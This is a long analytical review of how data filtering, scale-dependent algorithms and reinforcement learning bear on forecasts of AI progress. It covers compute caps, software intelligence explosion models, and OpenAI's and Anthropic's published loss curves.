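| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Strict filter: passes, and equivalent fresh text | Loose filter: passes, and equivalent fresh text |
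|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 4.1 trillion | 1.1, worth 4.1 trillion | 0.1, worth 4.1 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 11, worth 31 trillion | 1.3, worth 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 107, worth 61 trillion | 13, worth 290 trillion |

In the middle row, repetition reduces the value of the strictly filtered text by about a quarter, which the text's higher quality could easily outweigh. With a hundred times more compute, the strict filter would be better only if each of its tokens were worth almost five of the others.

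Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested a case like the middle row. They compared ten passes over the filtered DataComp-LM dataset with one pass over its source, which is ten times larger. The filtered text gave better scores at several compute budgets, but only after they raised weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double that. Fresh filtered text would have given 0.550. They expect the filtered text's advantage to disappear when data is much scarcer than compute.

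Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and trained models for as long as it helped. They compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions. With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text, but a 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do so. Larger models could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text separately from good text, whereas in a small model the two interfere.

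This doesn't contradict the experiments in which filtering gave better results, because those limited the amount of training. Mohri and colleagues also found that the compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the collection. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens to do better on the raw text than with RefinedWeb's filter, but about ten passes over 10 billion. For all 240 trillion tokens, they predict that raw text would overtake filtered text near 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run so far. The prediction could be far off because it extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested, but it gives developers no reason to stop filtering now.

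A developer can also keep the lower-quality text and label it. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes models trained on documents that each begin with a marker of their quality. Models trained on only the best documents got worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, apparently because training repeated the same text too often. Including the lower-quality documents, with their labels, helped at every level of compute, and the benefit grew as compute increased.

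## What follows for forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply two yearly growth rates, one for training compute and one for how efficiently methods use it. If developers use four times as much compute each year, and better methods make each operation three times as useful, "effective compute" grows 12-fold a year. The forecaster then estimates what a model trained with that much more compute could do. (The factor of three usually includes gains from better data.)

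This works only if the efficiency gain would be the same whatever happened to compute. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale, so part of each year's measured gain may come from using existing methods with more compute. Suppose new methods double efficiency each year, and every fourfold increase in compute makes the methods already in use another 1.5 times as efficient relative to those they replaced. While compute grows fourfold a year, the measured gain is 3. At other rates it is different:

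| Yearly growth in compute | Growth in effective compute if the gain is always 3 | Growth in effective compute if the gain depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| 4-fold | 12 | 12 |
| 16-fold | 48 | 72 |

The two forecasts agree as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, so it is hard to tell from past records which is right. If compute stopped growing, one would predict a 243-fold gain after five years and the other a 32-fold gain. Governments could stop the growth by limiting training runs. Compute could also stay almost constant during a short period when AI systems take over AI research and improve methods faster than anyone can build chips.

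### Would a limit on large training runs slow progress in methods?

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap every training run at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Developers could then train increasingly capable models under the cap, so the proposal would also restrict research on better methods, although it describes this as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

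How long the cap would remain effective depends on the rate of progress. The largest training run so far used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Years until a capped run matches today's largest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The proposal | 5.7 |
| 1.9 | Forethought's figure for past progress at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 9.7 |
| 1.3 | Byrnes's guess, without the transformer and the Chinchilla rule | 24 |

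A cap on the size of each run would not limit the number of runs. A company with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to spend could do 500 runs at the cap, or half a million runs of 10^21 FLOP. Researchers already test most ideas on small models, and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun found large gains using only eight graphics processors. If a method's gain is the same at every scale, researchers can find it with small runs.

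Forethought argues that many of the most important improvements are scale-dependent. In a small run, the gain from such an improvement may be too small to distinguish from the effect of better tuning, but in a large run it would be obvious. Someone who first tried a badly built transformer in 2026 might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and would still notice the improvement. On this view, a cap would slow progress in methods, and a ban on research would be less necessary than the proposal assumes.

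The two largest past improvements give this argument mixed support. Forethought cites an estimate that the transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the proposed cap, so small runs were enough to find it. But the Chinchilla rule was hardly better than Kaplan's at 10^20 FLOP, so a researcher comparing pairs of small models would probably have missed it.

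A cap on the size of training runs wouldn't stop developers from finding methods that are useful below it, because they could still test each idea at the largest size allowed. They would also keep the methods they had already developed in larger runs. But they would lose any extra gain a method gives in larger runs, and they might not discover methods that help only above the cap. Those methods would matter if governments later raised the cap or someone secretly exceeded it.

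Forethought is also sceptical of the reverse policy. The plan *AI 2040* would slow progress in methods while letting the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought argues that preventing the discovery of scale-dependent improvements would be hard, because more compute would make them easier to recognize and make new ones worthwhile. This seems right for improvements as large as the transformer, provided that someone tries them.

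### Could automated research speed up AI on fixed hardware?

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, better methods would let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which could find still better methods. A software intelligence explosion would occur if this loop kept accelerating without additional hardware. The loop would not keep accelerating if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI systems' ability to find them.

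Many models of this scenario depend on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Research inputs are the labour and computing power used for research. If r is 1.2, doubling them brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, that gain adds 1.2 doublings of research effort, which bring another 1.44 doublings of efficiency, and each round is larger than the last. The rounds grow only if r is above 1. If r is 0.8, successive rounds bring 0.8, 0.64 and then 0.51 doublings, and the total gain in efficiency never exceeds four doublings, or 16-fold.

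Forecasters estimate r from years in which compute was growing. If that growth inflated the measured gains, their estimate is too high for a world with fixed hardware. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but argues that the correction is probably small.

Davidson's example uses invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with newer methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company uses the scaling law for its 2025 methods to calculate that matching the 2026 model with those methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The gain from the newer methods is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3, which he rounds to 3.

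The company couldn't have tripled its compute on fixed hardware, so Davidson repeats the calculation at the 2025 budget. The new methods do as well with 10^25 FLOP as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25, which is a 2.5-fold gain.

A 3.3-fold gain is 1.74 doublings and a 2.5-fold gain is 1.32, so the correction reduces r by 24 percent. Whether this matters depends on how far r was above the threshold. If research inputs doubled during the year, r falls from 1.74 to 1.32, and an explosion is still possible. If inputs grew 2.8-fold, r falls from 1.16 to 0.88, and the feedback loop slows down.

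The correction is larger when compute has grown a lot since researchers discovered a method. Davidson imagines that mixture-of-experts layers give a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. A forecaster who measured the gain only after the scale-up would credit the full 4 to the discovery, although most of it came from the added compute.

He guesses that AI companies avoid most of this error by comparing their methods every few months. In his example, tripling the compute inflates the yearly gain by 33 percent. If the company instead compared its methods every three months, and their dependence on scale built up evenly over the year, the inflation would total about 8 percent.

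Forethought's notes support a larger correction. They use the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. With fixed compute, efficiency doubles every 13 months instead of every 7, which would reduce r by almost half. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress from other methods was much slower still.

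Mixture-of-experts layers could make the correction larger again. The MIT team assumed that these layers give a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 for 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20 for 10^20 FLOP. Because the papers disagree so widely about the size of the gain, they are better evidence that it depends on scale than of how strongly it does.

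Davidson and the notes reach different answers mainly because the notes compare new methods with LSTMs, which takes in years of growth in compute, while Davidson compares them with last year's methods, which takes in only one year. His choice is better if companies measure progress the way he guesses they do. But the size of his correction depends on an invented figure of 2.5 for how much the 2026 methods gain at the 2025 budget. If they gained only 1.5, r would fall by about two thirds. He therefore asks AI companies to publish how well their new methods do at older budgets.

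His calculation also assumes that researchers would have found the 2026 methods without more compute, but they may have recognized some of those methods only in larger experiments. Forethought notes that scale could also make a later explosion more likely. Many undiscovered improvements might help training runs of 10^32 FLOP but not runs of 10^27 FLOP, and past progress is a poor guide to how many there are.

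In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson interprets the report as showing that extra AI labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such shortages, but that scale-dependent methods could still make progress much slower on fixed hardware. METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks is some evidence against such a slowdown. But the speed-up happened while AI companies were still adding compute, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they couldn't.

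### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models to get their two rates for OpenAI's loss, about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

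A steady increase in compute would not produce such a break. Under a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so the loss should fall by less each year. OpenAI must have increased compute faster or used it more efficiently, unless the break is a measurement artefact.

OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the main stage of training. OpenAI's president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is long enough for a major training run, since one usually takes three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used compute that it previously couldn't use. gw considers this the default explanation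 but does not claim that it is certain.

The scores before 2026 fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 by November 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average.

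Anthropic's data also fit. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve on December 4, 2026. Techkoll reports that METR sees a less clear acceleration there than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Because the two companies used different text, only the shapes of the curves are comparable. If a newly discovered method available to both companies had caused the acceleration, Anthropic's curve should show a similar break.

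New methods could still have played a large part, since gw's account includes two years of them. AI systems may also have helped to develop them. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of improvements in training algorithms could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This prediction about the next year does not explain what happened in the last one.

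The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. There are several ways this could happen:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, a 5 percent increase in their average length would raise the loss by about 0.045, or two years of progress at the earlier rate.
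- The test text is OpenAI's own code, and recent models train more on code. They could have improved more on code than on other text.
- OpenAI admits that the sample of test text is small.

Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact. The tokenizer change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it doesn't explain a fall two years later. The small sample is less of a problem than it seems. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect all the scores similarly. The focus on code is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI has published no such series for ordinary prose.

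Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the 2026 rate, 12 to 17 months at the average rate since 2022, and about three years at the rate before 2026. If OpenAI was using up a backlog of research and compute, its progress should slow once the backlog is gone.

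### Was it methods or compute?

Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the fall came from better methods.

Even the total improvement is uncertain, because the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. The table shows how much compute would have to grow each year, with unchanged methods, to produce the observed falls in loss. The estimates start from a total loss of 0.90 and use two assumed values for the reducible loss and two exponents from earlier research, 0.18 from the Chinchilla experiments and 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues' transformers.

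| Reducible loss | Exponent | Growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.093 | 1.5-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 1.8-fold | 200-fold |

In every row, the fall before 2026 is smaller than the usual fourfold yearly growth in compute should have produced, even with no progress in methods. This supports gw's claim that OpenAI was not scaling up pretraining in the usual way.

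If OpenAI's compute also grew fourfold in 2026, the remaining gain, from methods and data, is anywhere between 1.3-fold and 50-fold. If its compute instead jumped 20-fold, compute alone would account for the whole gain in two of the four rows. The loss scores are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, but almost no evidence about whether methods or compute made the difference.

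OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing the compute used for each model. A better test would be to train two small models with the same compute and data, one using the 2023 methods and the other using the 2026 methods, and to repeat this at several levels of compute. That would also show whether the gain from the newer methods depends on scale, which Davidson needs to know.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

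Pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, one of the largest recent improvements. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

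These scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The best score has recently risen by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year of progress at that rate. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities but hardly changed the loss.

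Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up. The exception was a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that developers made several changes at about the same time, including letting models write much longer answers, so one can't attribute all of the acceleration to reinforcement learning.

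In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, though many people attribute Anthropic's to AI systems helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has accelerated once, and forecasters who expect repeated accelerations are overestimating future progress.

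In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but the capability index showed no matching break. Techkoll summarizes a tentative explanation by three METR researchers. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and progress in this can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. The main source of progress may have shifted over time between lower loss and better use of output, while the index kept rising at a similar rate.

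Reinforcement learning is a new method, but it also takes compute, both to train the model and to generate its long answers. As with pretraining, the gain may therefore depend on scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, though nobody has measured this properly. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.16 percent. A method that works well on a large model could therefore look useless on a small one.

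These gains would limit the effect of a cap on loss. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Unlike a cap on compute, a cap on loss would still apply if better pretraining methods let companies reach the same loss with less compute. But companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

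Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much improvement would remain if loss stayed fixed. The study covers 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. This percentage hardly changes when Ivanov measures loss on web text instead of code.

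Ivanov is unsure whether the same ratio would apply to the leading companies. If it did, a cap on loss would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. A company could also evade the cap by raising its measured loss without making its model less capable. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text. Even companies that didn't do this would have a strong reason to put more compute and research into reinforcement learning once they couldn't lower their loss any further, so progress under a cap could be faster than the 52 percent suggests.
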